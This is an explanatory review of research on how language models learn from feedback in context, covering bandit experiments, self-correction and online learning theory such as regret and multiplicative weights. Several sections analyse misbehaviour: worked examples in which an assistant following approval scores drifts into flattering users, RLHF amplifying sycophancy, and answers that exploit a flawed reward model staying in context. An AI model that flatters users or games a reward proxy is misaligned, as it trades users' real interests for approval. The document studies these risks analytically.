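Rewards make a much clearer difference when the harness uses them to decide what the model sees. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models sorted short texts into categories, such as bank customers' questions into 77 types. After each guess, the model was told whether it was right, but not the correct category, and then received a different text. The researchers measured accuracy on separate test examples, so retrying the same text could not inflate the results.

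The naive version kept every guess and verdict in the context and barely learned. It worked once the harness discarded all wrong guesses and raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Accuracy then climbed, with occasional sudden dips.

A steadier version randomly varied the examples in the prompt, including each past success with a probability of 10% for each new question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Variety matters because a system that stores only successes has no example of a category until the model happens to guess it correctly.

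A variant that used less compute maintained eight growing histories and picked one at random for each question. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini, one history became biased towards a single category, and the model started to predict only that category. The bias spread to the other histories, which lost their variety, and accuracy collapsed. Phi did learn with more than 32 histories, and Llama 3.1 8B did not have this problem with eight.

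In Monea and colleagues' experiments, removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all of the learning, the opposite of what Kwon and colleagues found. This is probably because Monea and colleagues' harness used the rewards to build a set of correct examples for the model to imitate, while Kwon and colleagues left the model to interpret good and bad attempts for itself. The failure of the naive version also fits the evidence that recording a model's mistakes can make it repeat them, although Monea and colleagues' models had to name a category without reasoning first.

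An accurate reward is often unavailable. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with agreement among the model's own answers. The harness retrieves unlabelled questions similar to the one at hand and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, tells the model which attempts matched, and asks it to reflect. With all this in context, the model answers the original question eight times, and a vote decides the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.9% to 18.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, an easier competition.

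Part of that gain comes from extra computation. At an equal token budget, a one-step version scored 71.0% on the MATH benchmark against 69.6% for the best of 16 independent answers, a difference of seven questions in 500. Its lead over the best of 16 was larger on AMC, 53.0% against 43.4%, but Reflexion scored higher than both, at 55.4%.

The majority answer was right on only 16.6% of AIME 2024 questions, yet 71.7% of the verdicts were correct. Most attempts were wrong and also differed from the wrong majority answer, so the model was correctly told that they had failed. But whenever the majority answer is wrong, every attempt marked correct is wrong. Deliberately false rewards reduced accuracy but still left it above the model's baseline, so correct verdicts weren't necessary for much of the benefit. Longer histories also sometimes reduced accuracy, with Qwen3-8B falling below its baseline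 on AMC after six and after ten retrieved questions.

### Stopping short despite near-perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models eventually fix almost all their mistakes when given expert feedback, as they should if poor feedback were the main obstacle. The models were Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, then explained the mistake. The test harness masked the final answer in the explanation. The model could retry up to ten times, with all earlier attempts and explanations in its context.

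With good explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below that accuracy.

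Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that remained for the two Claude versions, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the task, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to use it. Faulty feedback explained most of the rest.

On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already marked as wrong. This is especially odd because a solver that crossed off each rejected option would be certain to find the right one within ten attempts.

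Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Too little variety.** Raising the temperature after each failure hardly helped. It worked better to generate 25 answers and discard any that repeated an earlier wrong one, but accuracy still stayed below the target.
- **Familiar subjects.** Models might resist correction about things they met often in training. The researchers used Wikipedia page views as a measure of familiarity and found no consistent pattern.
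- **Hard questions.** The number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little relation to resistance, and different models got stuck on different questions.
- **Confidence.** The researchers sampled 50 answers and measured how much they varied in meaning. Where the answers were nearly all the same, feedback produced almost no improvement. Where they varied widely, it fixed roughly 40% to 80% of the errors.

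Of these, only confidence predicted resistance, but it may describe the problem more than explain it. The researchers sampled the 50 answers with the feedback already in the prompt, so a model that repeats its wrong answer regardless of feedback counts as confident by definition. Asking the models didn't explain the resistance either, because they replied more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and would update their view, including when they went on to repeat the mistake.

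### Outside checks and self-critique

The models in that experiment could tell when they were wrong. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* measured how much this matters. GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. When the harness used the correct answers to decide which questions needed another try, two rounds of revision raised the score to 89.7%. When the model had to judge its own answers, the score fell to 41.8%, because it tended to abandon right answers when the wrong options also looked relevant.

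Even the 89.7% is weak evidence of better reasoning. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among those not yet rejected would fix half the errors in two tries and raise the score to 87.9%. For GPT-4, the same guessing would have raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, but the model reached only 85.5%.

Newer models are better at finding their own errors, at least where checking is easy. When Song and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to keep retrying within its reasoning before answering, it solved 47% of the Game of 24 problems in one pass, up from 6%. It improved because it could check whether a sum came to 24. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 83.3% of AIME problems with Self-Refine, up from 66.6% without it. Using numerical rewards instead of self-critique gave 80.0%, only one problem fewer. Self-Refine used many rounds, though, so extra attempts may account for some of its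 gain.

This ability has limits, as GPT-OSS-20B's decline over repeated revisions showed. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the correct answer and asked them to correct their earlier reasoning, which should be easier than finding the mistake unaided. Accuracy still fell as their reasoning grew longer, in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Stronger models still benefit from outside information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed responses fixed the problem in 70% of naturalistic cases on its own and in 89% when it saw the user's feedback. Feedback raised a small model's rate from 26% to 53%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let frontier models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Resubmission added 25.2 percentage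 points when the models saw their true score and 9.3 when they got no feedback. The study counted a question as solved if any submission was right, so the 9.3 points could come from extra attempts alone. The larger gain with scores shows that feedback helped, although part of the benefit may come simply from ruling answers out.

### When revision beats starting again

Feedback is useful only if it improves results more than a fresh attempt would. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small code models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) up to eight tries at programming problems. Feedback from running the code did no better than a placebo message, with differences of 0 to 2.6 percentage points that could all be due to chance. Showing the two smaller models their own failed program, along with the placebo message, lowered the pass rate by 6 to 7 points compared with starting afresh.

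Revision did better in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), where language models wrote reward functions to train simulated agents in small grid worlds. The researchers compared a single reward function, the best of three independent ones, and one that the model revised using diagnostics from training. The best-of-three and revision methods had the same total training budget.

| Task | Single attempt | Best of three | Revised from diagnostics |
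|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Selection produced most of the gain on DoorKey and all of it on UnlockPickup. KeyCorridor is the only task with a large remaining difference that the diagnostics could explain, and the researchers treat even that comparison as descriptive. Specific feedback seems to help in other settings too. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), GPT-4o wrote more accurate database queries when feedback gave the location and type of an error than when the feedback was coarse.

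The same study found that three or four rounds produced most of the gain, and that further rounds could make weaker models worse. A harness can limit this decline by saving and delivering the best attempt instead of the last. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents repeatedly revised the data used to train other models. A later version beat the first in 14 of 24 settings. But of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended below it and five matched it.

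## What does online learning theory promise, and do language models meet its conditions?

In experiments, a history of feedback helps some models on some tasks, but some algorithms from online learning theory are proven to do well on any sequence of feedback, even one that an opponent designs to hurt them. However, the proofs concern only the score that the learner observes. If that score is a flawed proxy, a learner can meet its guarantee while its user loses more every round.

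### The experts problem

The basic setting is the experts problem, named after the task of deciding which of several advisers to follow. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, used it to test language models. A learner faces the same $d$ actions for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it commits to a policy $\pi_t$, which gives each action a probability, and the environment then sets a loss $\ell_t(a)$ for each action $a$. The learner's regret against the best single action is

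$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} \pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a) \;-\; \min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

An algorithm has "no regret" if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ for every possible sequence of losses. Total regret can keep rising, as long as regret per round falls towards zero. An algorithm whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, has a regret of 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

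With full-information feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action, including those it did not take. With bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it took. A deployed assistant usually gets bandit feedback, because users react only to the reply they see. No-regret algorithms exist for this case too. EXP3, a standard one, divides each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so that rarely tried actions are not undervalued. But these algorithms have to keep trying actions that look worse, which language models often fail to do.

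### Multiplicative weights

One of the simplest no-regret algorithms is multiplicative weights. Every action starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each action's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the action's reward in that round and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and it then chooses actions in proportion to their weights. If $S_t(a)$ is the total reward of action $a$ after $t$ rounds, the next policy is

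$$\pi_{t+1}(a) = \frac{e^{\eta S_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta S_t(b)}}.$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most $\frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$. The first term grows as $\eta$ shrinks, because a slow learner takes a long time to leave bad actions, and the second grows with $\eta$, because a fast learner overreacts to rewards that later reverse. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln d / T}$ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of $\sqrt{(T \ln d)/2}$. For two actions and 200 rounds, the regret is then at most 8.3.

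### A good learner that harms its user

In this invented example, an assistant can answer a certain kind of question honestly or with flattery. An honest reply is worth 1.0 to the user and gets an approval score of 0.6, while a flattering reply is worth 0.4 and gets 0.8. The assistant uses multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.1$ and starts with even weights. It receives the approval score that each kind of reply would get, but is not given the true value of either.

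Flattery's lead in total approval grows by 0.2 per round, so after $t$ rounds its weight is $e^{0.1 \times 0.2 \times t} = e^{0.02t}$ times the weight of honesty. After 100 rounds the ratio is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which gives flattery 88% of the weight. After 200 rounds the ratio is $e^4 \approx 54.6$, and flattery has 98% of the weight.

Each honest reply earns 0.2 less approval than a flattering one, but honest replies become rare so quickly that the total regret on approval never exceeds about 7. Each flattering reply gives the user 0.6 less true value than an honest one, and eventually almost every reply is flattering.

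| Rounds | Weight on flattery | Total regret on approval | True value lost, against always answering honestly | The same loss if the assistant had never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 5.7 | 42.9 | 30 |
| 200 | 98% | 6.8 | 99.6 | 60 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 7.0 | 579 | 300 |

This learner does very well by the theory's standard, because its regret per round falls to zero. But the user's loss in true value grows linearly, and after 1,000 rounds it is almost twice what it would have been with an assistant that ignored feedback and kept flattering half the time.

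A language model may not follow approval this closely. Models that respond to scores as little as the ones Kwon and colleagues studied would do less harm when the scores are a bad proxy, but they would also learn little from a good one.

### When following a proxy corrects behaviour

The example generalises. Let $\hat r(a)$ be the average proxy reward of behaviour $a$. Under multiplicative weights, the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ after $t$ rounds satisfy

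$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a)}{\pi_{t+1}(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(b)} + \eta\, t\,\big[\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big].$$

This equation does not include the true value of either behaviour. If $a$ is the better behaviour, learning moves the odds towards it only when $\hat r(a) > \hat r(b)$. Learning therefore corrects a misbehaviour if the proxy ranks the two behaviours in the same order as the true objective, and entrenches it if the proxy reverses the order. The size of the proxy gap and the learning rate affect only how fast the odds change.

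A behaviour such as flattery covers many different replies, though, and some score much better than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this case for training on human preferences. At its optimum, this training multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. This is the multiplicative-weights formula with $\beta$ in place of $\eta t$. The paper proves that the share of sycophantic replies to a prompt rises exactly when sycophancy and $e^{\beta r}$ have a positive covariance among the original model's replies. When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if sycophantic replies earn a higher mean reward than corrections do.

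Under strong optimisation, a behaviour with a lower average score can still become more common, because the few highest-scoring replies come to dominate. Suppose half of an assistant's replies are honest and all score 0.7. The other half flatter the user, and nine in ten of those are clumsy and score 0.5, while one in ten is skilful and scores 0.9, so flattery averages 0.54. With $\eta = 0.1$, flattery's share falls from 50% to 37.5% by about round 55, as the clumsy replies disappear. An experimenter who stopped there would report that feedback had corrected the flattery, but its share is back at 50% by about round 110 and reaches 85% by round 200.

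The same result holds when a harness selects the highest-scoring of several replies, and drawing more replies has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues' experiments found that reward gaps in favour of sycophancy were common and that the gap predicted which way behaviour would drift.

### Noise and systematic error

Inaccurate feedback doesn't always rank behaviours wrongly. Suppose users give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and each verdict flips with probability $p$ whatever the reply was. A reply that deserves approval with probability $q$ then receives it with probability

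$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + (1-2p)\,q.$$

The constant $p$ cancels when the learner compares two replies, so the gap between them is multiplied by $1-2p$. With $p = 0.3$, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.08, and the learner needs on average 2.5 times as many rounds to reach the same odds. The gap keeps its sign as long as people are wrong less than half the time.

A systematic error depends on the behaviour being judged. If a proxy gives flattery an undeserved bonus, it ranks flattery above honesty once the bonus exceeds the true gap in value between them. In the flattery example, approval undervalued the honest reply by 0.4 and overvalued the flattering one by 0.4. These errors total 0.8, more than the true gap of 0.6. Flipped verdicts can also be systematic, for instance if users often mark down unwelcome truths but rarely mark down praise.

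More feedback averages out random flips but not systematic error, and adding more people may not remove that error either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that checking whether they agree will not remove it.

### Keeping only high-scoring answers

Multiplicative weights needs a program that tracks totals. A frozen language model has only its context, but a harness can get a comparable effect by choosing what the context contains. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version. The model answers a question, and a separate network, called a reward model, scores the answer. The harness adds the answer to the context only if its score reaches a threshold. After a fixed number of attempts, the harness returns the answer with the highest score.

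Their explanation treats a language model as a mixture of sources, such as the different styles of answering in its training data. The answers in the context are evidence about which source is at work. If $\pi_\tau$ is the policy of source $\tau$ and $h$ is the history, the model answers question $x$ according to

$$\pi(a \mid x, h) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid h)\,\pi_\tau(a \mid x).$$

Every answer the harness keeps raises the probability of the sources most likely to have produced it. This may be why discarding wrong guesses helped Monea and colleagues' models.

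The theory assumes that any answer the reward model scores above the threshold is more probable, by a fixed margin, under the best source than under any other. The best source is the one most likely to produce the optimal answer. Yu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, filtering beats independent sampling on hard problems. If independent sampling needs $M$ attempts, the best source alone would need $M^*$, and the harness needs $\bar n$ to collect enough good answers, then filtering needs about $M^* + \sqrt{\bar n\,(M - M^*)}$ attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, if $M$ is 10,000 and $M^*$ and $\bar n$ are both 100, filtering needs about 1,100 attempts. On easy problems, where $M$ is smaller than $\bar n$, filtering gains nothing.

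In tests with two small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and science questions, filtering did better than independent sampling or keeping every answer. On three of the sets, however, the other methods caught up with more attempts. On one mathematics set, Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the three best answers so far, whatever their scores. This did worse than filtering by a score threshold, probably because all three answers can be wrong when a problem is hard.

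If high scores are typical of the wrong source, filtering shifts the odds toward that source just as efficiently. With a threshold of 0.7, a harness in the flattery example would keep every flattering reply and discard every honest one. If a flattering source is three times as likely as an honest one to produce each flattering reply, three accepted replies shift the odds in favour of the flattering source from even to 27 to 1. Multiplicative weights took about 165 rounds to produce the same shift.

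Yu and colleagues warn that answers which exploit a flaw in the reward model will stay in the context and steer later answers towards the same flaw. With a weaker reward model, filtering still beat the alternatives, but accuracy dipped slightly at the largest budgets, and they suspect such answers were the cause. One remedy they mention, filtering on a cautious lower estimate of the reward, should help where the reward model is uncertain but not where it is confidently wrong.

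### What written feedback adds

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much a learner can gain from written comments instead of scores. Their learner sees only text, never its reward, and has to use what the text implies to raise that reward.

In one of their examples, the learner must find a hidden sequence of $L$ reasoning steps, each with $S$ options. The table gives their measure of difficulty for four kinds of feedback, with a numerical example that ignores constant factors.

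| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 5 steps, 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | constant | 1 |

Tablan and colleagues' results with the bank agent fit this ordering.

Xu and colleagues also designed HELiX, an algorithm with a no-regret guarantee. It keeps several hypotheses about the task that fit all the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it explores by trying the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. Prompting a model with its history is more like acting on a single hypothesis that fits, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that such prompting has no no-regret guarantee. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing the moves,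 HELiX scored higher than plain prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper.

The guarantee requires unbiased feedback, meaning that the true hypothesis must, on average, fit the comments at least as well as any other. The comments can contain random mistakes. But if a user writes "exactly what I needed" after every flattering reply, the comments best fit the hypothesis that the task calls for flattery. Detailed comments would then lead the learner to the wrong conclusion faster than scores would.

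*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) adds a safeguard by testing each lesson drawn from feedback before the learner commits to it. On a film recommendation task, the method succeeded in 73% of cases within 20 evaluated attempts, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods. It also withstood corrupted lessons better than a method that simply accumulates lessons, as long as its test for false lessons remained reliable. A biased user could presumably make that test unreliable too.

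### How language models do on the experts problem

Park and colleagues measured whether frozen models behave like no-regret learners without an external algorithm. They put all past losses into the prompt as text and asked for the next round's probabilities, without telling the models to minimise regret. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B for comparison. The loss sequences were random or followed a straight line or a sine wave. Further experiments covered slowly changing environments, bandit feedback and repeated games, where the other players' choices determine the losses.

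No finite experiment can prove that regret grows sublinearly, so the researchers used two statistical tests. One checked whether regret per round fell more often than it rose. The other fitted a power of $t$ to the regret and treated an exponent below 1 as evidence of sublinear growth.

In most cases the models' regret grew sublinearly, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. The weaker models did worse. The results were similar in games of six classic types and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

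A model can pass these tests and still learn slowly. Over 500 rounds of random losses, with only the running totals in the prompt, GPT-4o's regret grew with exponents of 0.85 and 0.86. The exponents for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, were 0.60 and 0.64. At an exponent of 0.85, ten times as many rounds reduce regret per round by only 29%, compared with 60% at an exponent of 0.60.

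Park and colleagues then tried deliberately difficult sequences. Always taking the action with the lowest total loss so far fails badly when losses alternate, because each action has the lowest total just before its next large loss. GPT-4 avoided this failure by detecting the alternation and predicting the next loss. In a similar sequence that stopped alternating partway through, GPT-4 did very well with the full history but much worse than the standard algorithms when the prompt contained only totals. A harness that condenses a history into totals can therefore remove information the model was using.

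On two other sequences, neither test could rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo over 20 runs. In one, the losses again alternated, but random noise and a gradual decline made the pattern harder to see. In the other, an adversary saw the model's probabilities, then gave a loss of 10 to the action the model favoured and 0 to the other. A model that puts 80% on one action each round loses 8 per round. The losses of the two actions add up to 10 per round, so the better action averages at most 5, and the model's regret averages at least 3 per round. A learner can avoid linear regret here only by keeping its probabilities close to 50/50.

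To explain the successes, Park and colleagues point to follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. With one particular noise distribution, it picks each action with the same probability as multiplicative weights. Training text might teach a model to act this way. Suppose a document records that someone clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, and later names B as their favourite. The clicks are noisy evidence of a hidden preference, so a model that learns to predict the favourite from them learns to add up evidence and allow for noise. Park and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions about such data, the trained model has no regret even when an adversary picks the losses.

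The assumptions may not hold for GPT-4, whose training data are not public. As a check, the researchers fitted the noisy-leader rule to GPT-4's choices. The rule predicted those choices well on the sequences where GPT-4 had sublinear regret and badly on the two where GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 apparently can hedge like a no-regret learner but doesn't always do so.

### Training on regret

Park and colleagues also proposed a training method that minimises regret directly, without needing labels for the correct actions. The model plays against many sampled loss sequences, and the method adjusts its weights to reduce its regret, optionally concentrating on the worst sequences. For a very simple attention model, they proved that the best possible weights implement a form of follow-the-regularised-leader. Small transformers trained this way had sublinear regret even on the two sequences on which GPT-4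 had failed, although GPT-4 still did better in the repeated games.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also lower regret, as it did for two Gemma2 models trained on the rewards of bandit problems in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). Either kind of training improves how the model uses the losses in its context, but the weights are fixed again at deployment. If those losses come from approval biased toward flattery, a model with lower regret will flatter more.

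### Learners that an opponent can steer

A no-regret learner can also be vulnerable when its feedback is accurate, if that feedback comes from another player with its own interests. In this invented game, a supplier ships good or poor goods each round, and a purchasing agent chooses one of three responses. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the supplier's.

| Agent's choice | Good goods | Poor goods |
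|---|---|---|
| Order extra | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Order as usual | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Demand a refund | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the supplier commits to any fixed mix of good and poor goods and the agent responds as well as it can, the supplier earns at most zero. Suppose instead that the supplier ships good goods for 500 rounds and poor goods for the next 500, while the agent always picks the option with the highest total so far. The agent orders extra at first and builds up a total of 50, which it loses over the first 50 poor shipments. Demanding refunds would have lost 500 in the first half, and the total for that option catches up only at the very end, so the agent orders as usual for the remaining 450 rounds and the supplier earns 450.

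The agent ends with a total of zero, and no single choice would have done better over all 1,000 rounds, so its regret is zero. Its mistake shows only in a stricter measure called swap regret, which allows a different replacement for each action. If $\sigma$ is a rule that maps each action to a replacement, swap regret is

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\big[\ell_t(a) - \ell_t(\sigma(a))\big].$$

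Replacing "order as usual" with "demand a refund" would have gained the agent 450, so its swap regret is large.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved the general result. A learner is mean-based if it nearly always plays whatever has performed best so far, as multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and common variants of EXP3 do. In some games, an opponent can indefinitely earn more per round from such a learner than any fixed strategy would earn. Against a learner with no swap regret, the opponent gains essentially nothing from changing its strategy over time. The same is true against a no-regret learner with only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret. An opponent therefore can't steer the flattering assistant above in this way, but a biased proxy is enough to mislead it.

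The losses can be severe. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites earlier work in which a seller extracted almost all the value of trade from a mean-based buyer. Protection is harder to get in more realistic settings. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) reports that minimising full swap regret is intractable in games with more complex strategies, though efficient algorithms exist for a weaker version. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) considered a marketplace whose owner faces several sellers' pricing algorithms. The owner may profit by manipulating the algorithms as a group, even if each one has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues found algorithms that prevent this, but they must compute an equilibrium of a game in every round, which is believed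 to be infeasible for large games.

### Swap regret and newer models

A classical method for avoiding swap regret runs one no-regret learner for each action. Each learner works out what to play instead of its own action, and the method combines their answers into a single policy. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) showed that a small attention network can implement this method, with one attention head per action. It proved that training on swap regret could settle at the corresponding weights, but not that it always reaches them. When the training objective is ordinary regret, the weights at one such point implement the multiplicative-weights rule exactly.

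Their experiments used three actions and 20 rounds. In a variant of rock–paper–scissors, a network trained on swap regret could have gained an average of 0.063 per round by replacing one action with another, compared with 0.111 for uniformly random play and 0.062 for the classical method. Without a rescaling that the researchers had fixed beforehand, the network's figure was 0.097.

These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Park and colleagues' original experiments measured only ordinary regret. When GPT-4 followed the noisy-leader rule, it was close to mean-based, so it could in principle be steered. Its ability to spot patterns might have helped it detect the change of supplier, but the experiments did not test this.

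There is little evidence on newer models. Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that language models still struggle with simple online decisions, but the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more recent models on the related skill of choosing well under uncertainty, measuring regret as the shortfall from the best decision given the evidence. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5's average regret was 0.005, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's with high reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's regret rose to 0.029, of which 0.022 came from choosing badly given its own beliefs. Reasoning evidently helps a model act on what it has inferred, but these figures are for separate decisions and don't measure regret that builds up over rounds against a changing or hostile environment.

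## Do models lose their biases when they see the results of their choices?

Suppose a customer-service agent can settle a complaint with a replacement, which satisfies 80% of customers, or with a voucher, which satisfies 60%. The agent doesn't know these rates, so it tries each remedy once and from then on picks whichever has the better average so far. In 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.6), the first replacement fails to satisfy the customer and the first voucher succeeds. The replacement's average is then 0, and the voucher's average stays above 0 because it includes a success, so the agent never offers a replacement again. It satisfies about 200 fewer customers in every 1,000 than it would by always offering replacements.

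Every result in this example is accurate, and the agent follows the results exactly. It stays wrong because it sees only the outcome of the remedy it picked. If it overrates a remedy, it keeps using that remedy, and the new results bring the average down. But if it underrates one, it stops using it, so it gets no new evidence to correct the estimate.

To escape this lock-in, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes making a choice that looks worse in order to learn about it. If the agent picked at random for 5% of customers, it would offer a replacement to about one customer in 40. Four more tries would typically raise the replacement's average to 0.64, above the voucher's, so the agent would correct itself after about 160 customers.

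Researchers call this kind of repeated choice a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines, and call the options arms. The problem is harder for language models because they often favour an option before they get any feedback, perhaps for its name or its position in a list. Whether feedback removes this bias depends on whether the model tries the other options.

### A small preference for the first option

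In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a space explorer who visits Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt included all earlier visits and their results. They ran 200 games per condition.

In one condition, visits to either planet succeeded 25% of the time. The models almost always visited X first and then tended to settle on one planet. With the sampling temperature at zero, they made at least 80% of their visits to the same planet in 90% to 97% of games. After an unsuccessful visit, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time. Averages across games can hide this tendency. In one setting, DeepSeek split its visits evenly between the planets overall, mostly because it stuck to X in some games and to Y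 in others.

This persistence didn't reduce the models' rewards, since neither planet was better. In the other condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. At temperature zero, Gemini chose X in 98% of rounds and collected 74.2 rewards, close to the average of 75 expected from always choosing X. But X was the planet the models favoured at the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have abandoned a bad first choice.

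A higher temperature was a poor substitute for exploration. At the highest temperature, Gemini left a planet after about half of its losses and chose the better one in only 65% of rounds. Sampling noise continues regardless of the evidence, whereas useful exploration focuses on options about which little is known and stops once more is known.

To explain the rigidity, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model. It keeps an estimated value $V$ for each option and updates the chosen one after a reward $r$:

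$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V), \qquad P(\text{choose } Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau (V_Y - V_X)}}.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate, and a high $\tau$ means the model nearly always chooses the option with the higher estimated value. With equal planets, the fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22) and the fitted $\tau$ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

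That explanation seems incomplete. If a find counts as 1, a planet that yields one a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. A $\tau$ of 5 predicts that a model would switch from that planet to an untried one with a value of 0 in about 22% of rounds, far more often than the models did. The models probably also tended to repeat their last choice regardless of its result, which would fit the evidence that models tend to copy text in their context. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to future fits. They also limited each answer to a single token, so the models had no chance to reason.

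### Names that outweigh rewards

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, let their models reason before choosing and gave the options meaningful names. The three options paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. In the main comparison, each option's payout never varied, so trying each one once was enough to identify the best. In the helpful version, the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest".

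The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried and does not use names.

| Learner | Random strings as names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
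| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had misleading names, OLMo chose the worst one every time. It kept receiving a reward of 25 and never saw that another option paid 75, so the feedback gave it little reason to change. When the names were random strings, Qwen explored about as well as UCB1, so it could explore but didn't when a name seemed to indicate the best option.

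Gemini mostly resisted the misleading names, but they raised its regret to 0.56 when the options were items of clothing and the prompt described the user's tastes and climate. Each condition had only ten games, so small differences in these figures mean little.

The sign of the reward also affected how much the models explored. When Austin and colleagues changed the averages to −25, −50 and −75, keeping the gaps between options the same, the models explored much more. In a separate test, they forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another option when the reward was negative. A model that hasn't been given the range of possible rewards apparently treats a negative one as evidence that better options exist. Designers could perhaps encourage exploration by subtracting a constant from scores so that mediocre results become negative.

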